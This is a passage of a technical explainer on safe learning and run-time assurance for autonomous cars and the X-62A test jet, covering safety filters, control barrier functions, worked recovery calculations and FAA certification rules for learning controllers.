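A car can still learn from human takeovers in light traffic. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an uncrewed ground vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. A person could override it at any time. The algorithm gave the human's command a value of 1 and the overridden command a value of −1, then spread these values to similar situations in which nobody had intervened. It learns more from a takeover than Kendall's method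 does, because it also learns what the human did instead.

The vehicle behaved randomly at first, with frequent takeovers. After 40,000 steps it could drive straight, though its speed still fluctuated. The takeover rate rose again at about 50,000 steps, when the researchers introduced more pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete the training route alone, and it later handled a second route. Li and colleagues report that the 100,000 steps took about two hours, although at their stated rate of ten steps a second they would take 2.8 hours.

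Their simulations give a better idea of what the human prevented. An algorithm without a supervisor had a safety cost, roughly a count of collisions, of about 7,400 over a million training steps. With a supervisor, the safety cost was about 32 over 50,000 steps. Training was 20 times shorter, and the safety cost per step was about 12 times lower. Even with the human doing almost 30% of the driving, the vehicle still collided too often for a public road, though the number was acceptable in a simulator.

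Wayve, the company that grew out of Kendall's work, also turned to recorded driving. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* reports that Wayve employees collected less than 40 hours of data around Cambridge, and that the model could soon afterwards drive around the block. Learning from recordings requires no exploratory commands on the road, but the recordings mainly show competent driving and contain few examples of recovering from a bad mistake.

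### Predictive control on a full-size racing car

A racing car has to operate near the limit of its tyres, where a small error in the controller's model of the car can send it off the track. In *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing* (2019), Kabzan, Hewing and colleagues added learning to a controller whose model already included most of the physics. They tested it on a full-size driverless electric racing car that students at ETH Zurich had built.

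The controller repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead, as in the model predictive control described earlier. Its basic model treats the car as a bicycle, with one front and one rear wheel, and uses a simple formula for tyre forces. That is quick to compute but leaves out effects such as the movement of weight between the wheels. The learning part estimates what is missing:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + B d(x(k), u(k)) + noise

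The function f is the bicycle model, and d is its error. B adds this error to the forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. After every step, the car compares its measured motion with the model's prediction. If the model predicted a turn rate of 0.80 radians per second and the sensors measured 0.74, the error for that speed and steering angle is −0.06. A Gaussian process, which also guided the quadrotor trials, predicts the error for the next plan and gives the uncertainty of that prediction.

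The car produces far more measurements than it can process in real time, so the controller keeps only 300 data points and replaces old ones when new ones are more informative. Because the correction d depends on measured speed and steering, an error in d for fast corners won't necessarily worsen the predictions for slow ones.

The controller tightens the limits on its plan when its predictions are more uncertain. Suppose, as an invented example, that the car's centre may move 1.5 metres to either side of the track's centre line, and the controller keeps a margin of two standard deviations. If the predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the plan may use 1.3 metres on each side. If it rises to 0.4 metres, the plan may use only 0.7 metres. The controller also limits the combined braking, driving and cornering forces on each tyre, and leaves more grip unused where its prediction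 is uncertain. As data from later laps reduces the uncertainty, the car can drive closer to both limits.

Learning reduced lap times by about 10% while the car stayed within its safety limits. The controller drove as fast as its current model allowed and learned from the resulting data, but it did not try commands simply to gain information. New data therefore came mostly from conditions just beyond those its model already covered.

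This learning is much narrower than Kendall's. If the Gaussian process has no relevant data, its correction returns towards zero, leaving the car with the bicycle model. The planner also enforces the track limits explicitly, whereas the lane-following network learned about the edge of the lane only from takeovers. But the protection holds only if the uncertainty estimate is right. A wet patch can change the bicycle model's error without changing any of the inputs to the Gaussian process, which may then produce a wrong correction with low estimated uncertainty.

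Later work still combines a physical model with a learned model of its error. *Learning Model Predictive Control with Error Dynamics Regression for Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes a version that ran on a full-size car from the Indy Autonomous Challenge, a driverless racing competition. Other versions have run only in simulation. For example, *Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (2025) reports good results on two simulated tracks but leaves experimental validation to future work.

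### A heat pump that learned on a test bench

Developers can reduce the danger further by limiting learning to a part of the car that does not steer or brake. Garg, Silvas and Willems (2025), in *Safe and time-efficient exploration in Reinforcement Learning-based control*, applied reinforcement learning to the heat pump that cools the cabin of an electric car. The algorithm chose a target for subcooling, which is how far the refrigerant cools below its condensing temperature and which affects the heat pump's efficiency. The reward was the efficiency minus a penalty for missing the desired air temperature.

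A poor choice can raise the pressure after the compressor above its limit, which was 21 bar in most of the tests. The safety mechanism measures the remaining margin h and computes

B = −(1/ζ) log( γh/(1 + γh) )

where ζ and γ are positive constants. B is small when the pressure is well below the limit and grows rapidly as h approaches zero. When the algorithm wants to move beyond the settings it has already tried towards the limit, it takes a step of size ε/B, so the steps shrink as the pressure rises. Garg and colleagues set ε at 30 and stopped the search when B reached 170, which they matched to a pressure 1 bar below the limit. The last permitted step was therefore about 0.18 °C.

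A Gaussian process directed the search toward settings that were still uncertain and might be good. The method did not need a model of the heat pump, but it needed a safe starting point, a measurable pressure, a suitable ε and the assumption that pressure moves steadily in one direction as the setting changes. The researchers warn that too large an ε can carry the system past the limit, so the shrinking steps reduce the risk but do not eliminate it.

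In simulation, the safe method reached its final setting in 18 trials and 1.5 hours without exceeding the pressure limit. Random exploration took 25 trials and 2.08 hours, and a method that always tried the most uncertain setting took 22 trials and 1.83 hours. Both exceeded the limit, and both searched a wider range, from 3 to 40 °C, which explains some of the extra time. The safe method stopped at 23.7 °C, while the best setting was 24 °C, and lost only about 0.1% of the reward.

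The algorithm also learned on a real vehicle, which ran on a dynamometer (rollers that let the wheels turn while the vehicle stays in place) in a climate chamber. At 35 °C and 10% humidity, it tried eight settings and settled on 15.3 °C, close to the true best of 14.4 °C. With the pressure limit lowered to 19 bar, it explored less and settled on 14.8 °C. Both results were within 2% of the best possible reward, and the pressure stayed below its limit throughout. The best setting was well away from the limit in both tests, so they tested the safety mechanism less severely than the simulation did.

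Garg and colleagues compared the exploration methods only in simulation. The vehicle did not learn on the road, though they describe their work as a step towards that. The heat pump suited the method because each trial could wait about five minutes for the temperatures and pressures to settle. A car in a bend doesn't settle, and its safety margin can disappear before the algorithm finishes averaging the measurements. Crossing the edge of a lane may also kill someone, which is far worse than the compressor damage that may result from breaking the heat pump's pressure limit.

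### Exploring in simulation

The main alternative is to train the controller in a simulator, where dangerous mistakes do no harm, then freeze its parameters and put it in the car. A simulator can also run many cars at once, which helps because unrestricted reinforcement learning can need a huge amount of practice. *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (Remonda, Xi and colleagues, 2026) cites a program that beat the best human players of the racing game Gran Turismo after 45,000 hours of driving, or more than five years without a break.

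Driving models that learn by imitation can improve with practice in simulation. *MindDrive* (2025) describes a model that learned first from recorded examples and then by trial and error. Its success rate was 9.09 percentage points higher than with imitation alone on the routes it practised, and 4.7 points higher on other routes. It did worse on some routes, apparently because the new learning had overwritten useful behaviour. Because the average can rise while some results get worse, developers have to retest situations that the old version handled well.

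A controller trained in a simulator faces two differences on the road, which *Sim2Real-AD* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) calls the observation gap and the dynamics gap. The simulator can supply a complete view from above with every road user correctly labelled, while a real camera captures only part of the scene, and objects in it may be misidentified. The same steering command also produces different motion in a vehicle with a different wheelbase, steering ratio or actuator delay. The two gaps make each other worse, because a controller that misreads the scene chooses a poor command, which the vehicle then carries out differently than expected.

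Huang and colleagues trained a policy in the CARLA driving simulator and ran it on a full-size Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin. Existing software labelled the objects in the camera image, and a geometric calculation turned the labelled image into the overhead view the policy had learned to use. Another module converted the policy's output into physical commands for the van. Calibration took about 30 minutes, and the policy did not train on any real driving. The van followed another car, avoided obstacles and responded to stop signs. The researchers call this a proof of concept.

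*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents another solution to the dynamics gap. The policy drives a virtual car and the real car is kept aligned with it, so the policy never has to deal with the real tyres directly. The deviation between the two cars stayed small, but the researchers left higher speeds and off-road driving to future work. Better alignment would not help if the road were too slippery for the real car to follow the virtual one.

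The choice of simulator can determine whether a policy works. *RoboRacer Arena* (2026), which describes a system for building simulated racetracks, compares policies on small-scale cars. A policy trained in an older simulator crashed after nine laps at a requested speed of 3 metres per second, after eight laps at 4 and after three laps at 5. The policy trained in the new system completed ten laps at 4, 5 and 6 metres per second. Its average sideways error was 9.3 centimetres, compared with 14.8 for the older simulator's policy. It averaged 83% of the requested speed, while the other policy averaged 106%. Slower driving cannot explain the whole difference, since 83% of 6 metres per second is well above 106% of 3. The size of the advantage remains uncertain because there were only nine runs in total.

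Knowledge of the route seems to transfer better than a crude model of the car. Remonda and colleagues tested this by training on simple physics simulations and then continuing in a much more detailed racing simulator, which stood in for reality. They measured how far the car drove between incidents, meaning that it left the track or stalled:

| Information taken from the simple simulation | Miles per incident |
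|---|---|
| None | 34.6 |
| Shape of the track only | 49.7 |
| Motion of the car only | 17.5 |
| Both | 68.8 |

The car's simulated motion was harmful by itself but useful when combined with the track. A common remedy for an inaccurate simulator is to vary its grip, mass and engine power at random so that the policy learns to cope with a range of cars. This helps only if the range includes the real car. In another experiment by the same researchers, adding this variation to a mixture of simple and detailed simulation data raised the distance driven per failure from 11.3 to 13.3 miles.

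Other people are harder to simulate than tyres, because their behaviour depends on what the car does. *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes tests of a full-size driverless car at the Yas Marina circuit in Abu Dhabi, including high-speed driving and close racing. The researchers left some interactions with opponents to simulation, where they could repeat adversarial tests and reproduce failures. A policy that does well in simulation can still fail against real opponents if the simulated ones yield when real ones would not.

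### Learning that continues on the real vehicle

Developers can also train a controller in simulation first and then correct it on the real vehicle. *Continual-RL for Generalization in Autonomous Racing on the RoboRacer Platform* (2026) reports a small-scale car's lap times after 5, 10 and 15 minutes of training on the test track. The fastest learned policy beat a conventional controller by 6.4%.

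In October 2026, Remonda and colleagues had a full-size driverless race car learn as it drove. They first trained a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of a series of commands, on simple physics simulations and a commercial racing simulator. They then added 11 minutes of real driving in set manoeuvres, such as full acceleration and circles at different speeds. On an oval track, the car used this model to plan and kept retraining it on a mix of old and new data. The share of new data in each training batch rose gradually to half.

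To discourage risky plans, the planner used several networks that each estimated the value of a command. It subtracted a penalty from the score of any plan on which they disagreed:

score = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

In simulation, removing the penalty raised the number of failures from 9 to 20 and cut the distance between incidents from 37.6 to 8.3 miles. The penalty is less strict than the tightened track limits on the ETH Zurich car, because a large enough predicted reward can outweigh it. The networks may also agree on a wrong answer.

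The table shows four successive sessions of eight runs each. A run's time counted only if the car finished and never went more than one metre off the track.

| Real driving data before the session | Successful runs | Best valid time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 3 of 8 | None | 11.0 m/s |
| 18 minutes | 5 of 8 | 51.43 s | 14.6 m/s |
| 39 minutes | 6 of 8 | 50.18 s | 13.6 m/s |
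| 44 minutes | 8 of 8 | 49.55 s | 15.4 m/s |
| Conventional predictive controller | All | 52.47 s | 14.3 m/s |

The final version averaged about 55 km/h, 5.6% faster than the conventional controller. Real data made up 1.13% of its training data before that session. The simulations were essential, since a version trained only on real data drove so erratically that the team stopped it for safety.

Ten of the 32 runs failed. A car that runs wide on an empty oval usually has room to recover, but the same error on a two-lane road could put it in front of a lorry. All eight runs in the last session succeeded, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. Remonda and colleagues acknowledge that the car can still leave its safety limits while adapting. They tested it on one track and one surface, without opponents.

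In the same month, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Execution*, replaced the human supervisor from the Tianjin campus with a safety filter. Their uncrewed vehicle first learned from 24 human demonstrations of driving around obstacles. It then practised two new layouts while the filter checked every proposed movement and changed those that would bring the vehicle too close to an obstacle. The filter's rule was

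h(k+1) ≥ ρ h(k)

where h is the safety margin and ρ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If ρ is 0.9 and the margin is one metre, at least 90 centimetres must remain after the next step. The vehicle can approach an obstacle but has to slow its approach as it gets closer.

The rule applies to predicted motion, so prediction errors can use up the margin. Li and colleagues prove that if the margin after each step is at most e smaller than predicted, it can eventually fall as low as −e/(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.9 and an error of 2 centimetres per step, that is 20 centimetres past the limit. A designer who knows the largest possible error can add e/(1 − ρ) to the margin in advance.

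Filtering alone did not ensure that the vehicle learned anything useful. In simulation, a version without the researchers' additions to the learning method performed worse after a million steps than at the start, and the filter corrected 37% of its commands. The full method learned from each correction and predicted which commands would lead to corrections later. On the real vehicle, in one layout, the filter corrected 0.68% of the full method's commands, compared with 4.31% for a policy that had only imitated the demonstrations. At ten decisions a second, that is an average of one correction every 15 seconds instead of one every 2.3 seconds.

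With the filter off, the trained policy completed all 20 test runs in each layout it had practised, though 20 runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate of almost 14%. Li and colleagues then froze the policy and tested it on a corner with two obstacles that it had not encountered in training, where it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. The fixed controller on which the filter was based succeeded in 17, and in one of its failures it hit the second obstacle.

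## The X-62A test jet and backup controllers

The US Air Force has let learned controllers fly a full-size fighter jet with people on board. The jet, the X-62A, is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to Edwards AFB's *X62A Vista*, it first flew in 1992, and almost a thousand students and staff of the Air Force Test Pilot School have used it to practise testing aircraft with dangerously poor handling. It therefore had protection against bad controllers long before it carried a learned one.

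Learned programs, which the Air Force calls agents, flew the jet 12 times in December 2022, as Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, names four developers whose agents took part for the agency. DARPA met no major problems, but the jet behaved somewhat differently than in the simulations. In 2023 the agents flew against F-16s with human pilots, which DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls the first such tests in the air.

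### Learning between flights

The agents learned by trial and reward in simulation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* quotes DARPA programme manager Ryan Hefron as saying they ran "billions" of simulations. The simulations at first left out the loads that would break the aircraft, so engineers added structural limits before the live flights.

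Once flying began, engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes, and they could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software were changed across 21 flights, or about 4,800 lines per flight. Shield AI, one of the developers, said in The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) that in one four-week test window the team changed more than 30,000 lines and refined up to 8 million neural network parameters per agent.

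These accounts describe offline learning with very short gaps between versions. None describes an agent changing its own parameters in the air, though none explicitly rules it out. Hatch and Kozaitis, in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*, write that the jet can develop and test capabilities "in real-time using machine learning", but that phrase could equally describe engineers swapping agents. Engineers sometimes loaded an agent after takeoff, so the software could change during a flight without any learning on board.

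The same jet had already carried a controller that did adapt in flight, an L1 adaptive controller that students at the school tested in 2016. Ball's *VISTA gives TPS clearer view of new flight control system* describes it as a backup that quickly learns an aircraft's flying characteristics after a failure. If a problem arose, a separate computer locked out the experimental controller and returned control to the safety pilot, according to the University of Illinois' *Upcoming F-16 testing featured in Aviation Week*.

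Later projects kept the training in simulation. In 2025, students and Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents for evasive manoeuvres in the Have Remy project. Aerospace America reports that they trained the agents in simplified simulations with randomly varied dynamics, moved the best ones to more realistic simulators, and chose at least five for about six live flights. In April 2026, agents used an infrared sensor to steer the jet towards other aircraft, completing 27 runs in eight flights, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026). Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme that month, which tested an outside developer's agent and new safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the operator.

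### Safety trips and safety pilots

Because the agents changed so often, the case for flying them depended on a fixed safety system. The Air Current describes a set of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The Air Force left this system unchanged when it upgraded the jet for machine learning. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said every test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

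Other protections applied before a trip became necessary. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote the software that connected the agents to the aircraft and built training rules and safety protocols into it. On Have Remy flights, the crew took off by hand, selected an agent on a tablet and started it. They took back the controls when the manoeuvre ended or the agent exceeded its safety parameters.

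Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage an agent during the 2023 flights against other aircraft. Even if there had been no disengagements in all 21 flights, the true rate could still be as high as 13% of flights, at 95% confidence. Kohler does not report the number of automatic trips, which would be a better measure of how often the agents came near a limit.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

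The X-62A uses run-time assurance, in which a verified monitor checks an unverified controller and overrides it when needed. An influential early version was the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. They wanted engineers to be able to upgrade the control software on a running machine without a faulty upgrade endangering it. In Simplex, a complex controller runs the machine while it stays in a safe region. If the machine nears the edge of that region, a switch gives control to a simple controller.

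The designer works out that region from the simple controller. Suppose dx/dt = Ax describes the machine under its backup controller. The designer looks for a matrix P that makes

V(x) = xᵀPx

fall continuously until the machine comes to rest at its target. A machine that starts with V below some value c then stays below c for as long as the backup controller is in charge. If every state with V below c also respects the safety limits, the monitor only has to compute V and switch before it reaches c. The proof does not depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without repeating the proof.

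ASTM International, a standards body, published an aviation standard based on this idea, F3269, for uncrewed aircraft in 2017 and broadened it to other aircraft in 2021. The standard's term for the unverified part, which could be a neural network, is the complex function. A safety monitor checks the aircraft's state against set limits, a switch selects which commands reach the aircraft, and one or more recovery functions bring it back to a safe condition. An input manager checks the data that these parts receive. Developers concentrate their most rigorous work on the protective parts because those must work when the complex function fails.

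Designers must also decide when to give control back. If the switch returned it as soon as the jet was one metre inside the limit, a bad controller could push the jet straight back out, and the two controllers would keep alternating. To prevent this, designers often require a larger margin for returning control than for taking it away.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), an early hazard analysis for the X-62A, examined a neural network that would fly the jet in formation behind another aircraft, with run-time assurance to prevent a collision. Much of the protection lay outside the software. The team planned to fly only by day, with two aircraft and no adversary, and to simulate every scenario first. A safety pilot would be ready to take over at any time.

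### When the monitor must act

Suppose a learned controller is flying a jet at 200 metres per second in a 20-degree dive, and the jet must not descend below a set altitude. The backup controller recovers with a 4 g pull-up, in which the wings produce four times the lift needed for level flight. The monitor, switch and control surfaces take one second to respond.

During that second, the jet descends 200 × sin 20° = 68 metres. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, model an aircraft with level wings as changing its pitch angle at a rate of g(N − cos θ)/v. Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, N is the load factor (4 in this case), θ is the pitch angle and v is the speed. Setting cos θ to 1 simplifies the sum and slightly overstates the height lost. The jet then follows a circular arc with a radius of

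v²/((N − 1)g) = 200²/(3 × 9.81) ≈ 1,359 metres

It loses 1,359 × (1 − cos 20°) = 82 metres before its path is level. The monitor therefore has to act when the height z above the floor is no less than

z = vt sin γ + v²(1 − cos γ)/((N − 1)g) + m

where γ is the dive angle, t is the delay and m is a margin. Without the margin, z is 150 metres. The result changes considerably if one of the assumptions is wrong:

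| Situation | Lost during the delay | Lost in the pull-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 68 m | 82 m | 150 m |
| Two-second delay | 137 m | 82 m | 219 m |
| Only 3 g available | 68 m | 123 m | 191 m |
| 30-degree dive | 100 m | 182 m | 282 m |

A monitor set for 4 g would let a jet that can pull only 3 g sink 41 metres below the floor. The calculation also assumes level wings. If the jet is banked, the backup controller must first roll it upright, and the jet descends roughly another 68 metres for every second of rolling.

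A further assumption is that the dive does not get steeper during the delay, although the learned controller is still in command. If it pushes the nose down at −1 g for that second, the dive reaches about 25 degrees and the recovery needs about 210 metres. This can happen in practice. To turn left, one Have Remy agent banked right and pushed the nose down, lifting the crew out of their seats, and then dived. The monitor therefore has to allow for the worst command the controller could give before the switch takes effect.

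### The control barrier function condition

A switch leaves the learned controller alone until the last safe moment and then replaces it completely. A safety filter changes the command gradually as the limit approaches. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. This is the continuous-time form of the rule in Li and colleagues' filter. If h starts at h₀, it can never fall below h₀e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

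For a vehicle with dynamics dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)u, the condition becomes

∇h · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh

The command u appears only in a linear term, so a computer can quickly find the allowed command closest to the one the learned controller produced.

The designer must choose h so that some available command always satisfies the condition within the safe set. Height above the floor does not work for the jet. Pulling up changes the dive angle first and the height only afterwards, so a jet diving steeply one metre above the floor is doomed whatever it does. Subtracting the height needed for the pull-up solves the problem:

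h = z − v²(1 − cos γ)/(3g)

With the same simplification as before, and ignoring the delay, this gives dh/dt = −v sin γ (4 − N)/3. The filter therefore requires

N ≥ 4 − 3αh/(v sin γ)

The table gives the result for a 20-degree dive with α set at 0.5 per second.

| Height above the floor | h | Smallest load factor allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 318 m | −3.0 g |
| 282 m | 200 m | −0.4 g |
| 182 m | 100 m | 1.8 g |
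| 132 m | 50 m | 2.9 g |
| 82 m | 0 m | 4.0 g |

If the learned controller commands 1 g, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 282 metres but raises it to 1.8 g at 182 metres. In a real dive, this early correction would make the descent shallower, so the jet might never need the full 4 g. A switch would leave the 1 g command unchanged down to 82 metres and then raise it to 4 g in one step.

The smoother behaviour makes a filter harder to verify. With a switch, engineers must show that one known manoeuvre works from every state in which the monitor might start it. A filter still partly follows the learned controller's requests near the limit, and the size of each correction depends on the model. If the model overestimates how strongly a command raises h, every correction is too small.

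### Flight tests of a safety filter

Singletary and colleagues tested a related filter on the X-62A in September 2024. Over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and load factor. The team calls these tests the first use of control based on barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

Their filter does not solve the inequality directly. It repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, from the jet's current state. The margin h is positive if the simulated jet stays within every limit and finishes the turn. The filter then mixes two commands:

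u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and λ is 1, so the backup manoeuvre has full control. In an invented example, β is 0.01 per metre, the pilot requests 1 g and the backup manoeuvre requires 4 g. At a margin of 100 metres, λ is 0.37 and the jet receives a command of 2.1 g. At 300 metres, λ is 0.05, so the filter already has a slight effect.

The jet stayed inside its permitted area and between its floor of 18,700 feet and its ceiling of 22,700 feet, even as the pilot pushed against both altitude limits. Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, but the measured load factor briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. The filter capped the command at 4 g using a model that assumed a simple lag between command and response, but the real aircraft overshot. The model also treated the jet as a point, ignored wind and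 assumed constant airspeed, although the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. The safety proof applies to this simplified model, so a designer who wants it to cover the real jet has to add a margin for the difference.

The filter also began to act rather far from the altitude floor. When the pilot kept pushing down, the jet oscillated gently because control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup manoeuvre. Giving the backup manoeuvre more authority near the floor would reduce the oscillation but leave the pilot less control, so the researchers accepted the oscillation.

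These tests did not include a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation that combined one with a filter. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a detailed model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, and the filter steered it away. The network had to hold a given altitude, heading and speed, which challenged the filter less than abrupt manoeuvres would have.

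### When no command passes

A filter that uses a learned model has to allow for the model's uncertainty, usually by requiring a command to be safe in the worst case. If the uncertainty is large, there may be no command that qualifies.

Suppose damage has made the diving jet's elevator less predictable, and the model can only predict that a full pull will produce between 3 and 5 g. In the worst case N is 3, so dh/dt is −68/3, or about −23 metres per second. With α at 0.5, the condition allows that rate only while h is at least 46 metres. Closer to the limit, even a full pull fails the test and every other command is worse, so the filter can't find an acceptable command when the jet most needs one. Yet a full pull might produce 4.5 g and save the jet.

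Most designers deal with this by assuming that a safe backup controller exists. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't need one. When no command passes, the controller explores using a bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose rewards are unknown. It uses the barrier function to favour data that will help keep the vehicle safe. A Gaussian process updates the model after each measurement, which reduces the uncertainty until some command passes again. In the example, a full pull that measured 4.4 g, give or take 0.1, would be enough.

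SafeOpt tries only settings that it can already show to be safe, whereas the method of Capone and colleagues explores because it can no longer show that any command is safe. They prove that the vehicle still stays safe, without a prior model or a backup controller, and believe theirs is the first learning-based method to achieve this.

The proof requires the true system to lie in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a family of functions whose smoothness depends on the chosen kernel. Proofs of this type usually also need an upper limit on the function's norm, which Fiedler and colleagues found designers could only guess. The method also needs a valid barrier function. If the damaged jet can pull only 3 g, the barrier function designed for 4 g is wrong, and collecting more data will only make it clearer that the jet cannot stop in time.

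An aircraft also has little time for trials. The diving jet descends 68 metres in a second, so a trial that takes a second to produce a clear measurement uses nearly half of the 150 metres calculated earlier. The method seems better suited to vehicles that respond quickly to commands and still have some distance left when the filter runs out of options.

### Evidence from automatic ground collision avoidance

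Run-time assurance has been used on ordinary F-16s since 2014, when the US Air Force began fitting them with automatic ground collision avoidance. The system compares the jet's predicted path with the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Singletary and colleagues describe ground collisions as the leading cause of F-16 deaths and note that pilots can lose consciousness or become disoriented in hard manoeuvres. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system has saved lives.

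That record shows that an automatic monitor can take over a crewed jet in service and recover it. But the system protects against only one hazard, with one well-tested manoeuvre, and human pilots seldom need it. Suppose the recovery fails once in 10,000 takeovers. If pilots trigger it once in 10,000 hours, recoveries fail at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. If an exploring controller triggers it once an hour, the rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour, 100,000 times the aircraft target for catastrophic failures. A monitor that is good enough for human pilots may therefore be inadequate for a learned controller that triggers it much more often.

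Critics also point out that a monitor can share the controller's sensor errors. If the altimeter in the dive example reads 100 metres too high, the learned controller flies too low and the monitor intervenes 100 metres too late. Separate sensors reduce this risk. *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* (Neogi, 2024), which gives guidance for machine-learned aircraft components, recommends independence between components and says developers must check their assumptions about the environment during operation as well as at the design stage. A second altimeter does not correct every shared error, though. Ground collision avoidance relies on a stored terrain map, so it cannot detect a new mast that is missing from the map, even if the altitude reading is accurate. On the X-62A, a safety pilot looking out of the window can catch some of these errors.

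Some states have no safe fallback. A car can often brake to a halt, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, and one that is too slow cannot pull 4 g. Nearby aircraft can also leave too little time to recover. In the 2023 tests, the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart, slightly more than the one-second delay in the dive example. Neogi lists the lack of a safe default state and a pilot's inability to intervene among the factors that may matter most to the safety of a machine-learned function.

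The monitor can be designed to act before the vehicle enters such a state. Singletary and colleagues do this by including in their safe set only states from which the simulated backup manoeuvre succeeds. This works as long as the vehicle starts inside the set and the model remains accurate. Sudden damage can put the vehicle outside the set and make the model inaccurate at the same time, and an uncrewed aircraft has no safety pilot on board to take over.

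Acting earlier also causes more unnecessary takeovers. In the dive example, an extra margin of 150 metres would make the monitor intervene 2.2 seconds sooner, even if the controller was about to pull up by itself. A pilot who finds such interruptions annoying may switch the system off. For a learning controller, each interruption also prevents it from collecting data near the limit, where its model may be least accurate. The designers of ground collision avoidance ranked preventing collisions below doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. The system therefore waits until a competent pilot would normally have pulled up already. Waiting that long is reasonable because the pull-up is predictable on an undamaged F-16. When the recovery is less certain, the monitor has to act earlier and will interrupt the controller unnecessarily more often.

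## Civil aviation rules on learning in flight

The X-62A flies under military authority, with a safety pilot on board. To sell a civil aircraft with a controller that learns in flight, a company needs approval from a civil authority, usually the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both authorities approve aircraft based on evidence about a fixed design, which a controller that keeps learning does not have.

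### Tracing requirements to code

Developers of aircraft systems usually follow the guideline ARP4754 for the aircraft and its systems, and DO-178C for the software. Under both, engineers break each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code for it. Suppose an autopilot must hold altitude to within 100 feet. Engineers might derive a software requirement that the elevator moves 0.02 degrees for every foot of error, up to 5 degrees. A programmer writes code to compute this, and a tester checks that an error of 100 feet produces 2 degrees and an error of 400 feet produces 5.

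Reviewers follow these links in both directions. Every requirement must lead to code and a test, and every piece of code must lead back to a requirement. If no test runs a line of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there. The check becomes stricter at higher assurance levels. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

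If a neural network with 10,000 weights computes the elevator command, the program that runs it consists of a few loops that multiply and add, so a single test input runs every line. This test satisfies the rule about statements but shows almost nothing about safety, because the network's behaviour depends on its weights.

According to the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, traceability is lost between the system's requirements and the detailed ones, because a designer cannot derive a neural network's weights from the system's requirements or show afterwards that the weights cover them. Engineers can trace the code that runs the network only as far back as the description of the network. Failure analysis is also harder, because engineers may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. The FAA suggests compensating with extensive stress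 tests of the learned component, followed by more tests of the system and the whole aircraft.

A frozen network at least stays the same after those tests. A network that learns in flight may have different weights from the ones a tester examined the day before, and two aircraft of the same type may handle differently.

### The FAA's learned and learning AI

The FAA calls a system "learned AI" if its parameters stay fixed in service (offline learning) and "learning AI" if it continues to change in service (learning during operation). The FAA avoided the words "online" and "offline" because readers might think they referred to an internet connection.

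For learned AI, the developer completes the safety work before release. The airline or manufacturer may use data recorded in service to train an improved version, but each new version must go through safety assurance before it is used in flight. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for this, although the software guidance needs new methods. It cites the latest standards for airborne collision avoidance, known as ACAS X, as an existing example. These standards use risk models developed through machine learning, while the older ones used logic that engineers had written around particular scenarios.

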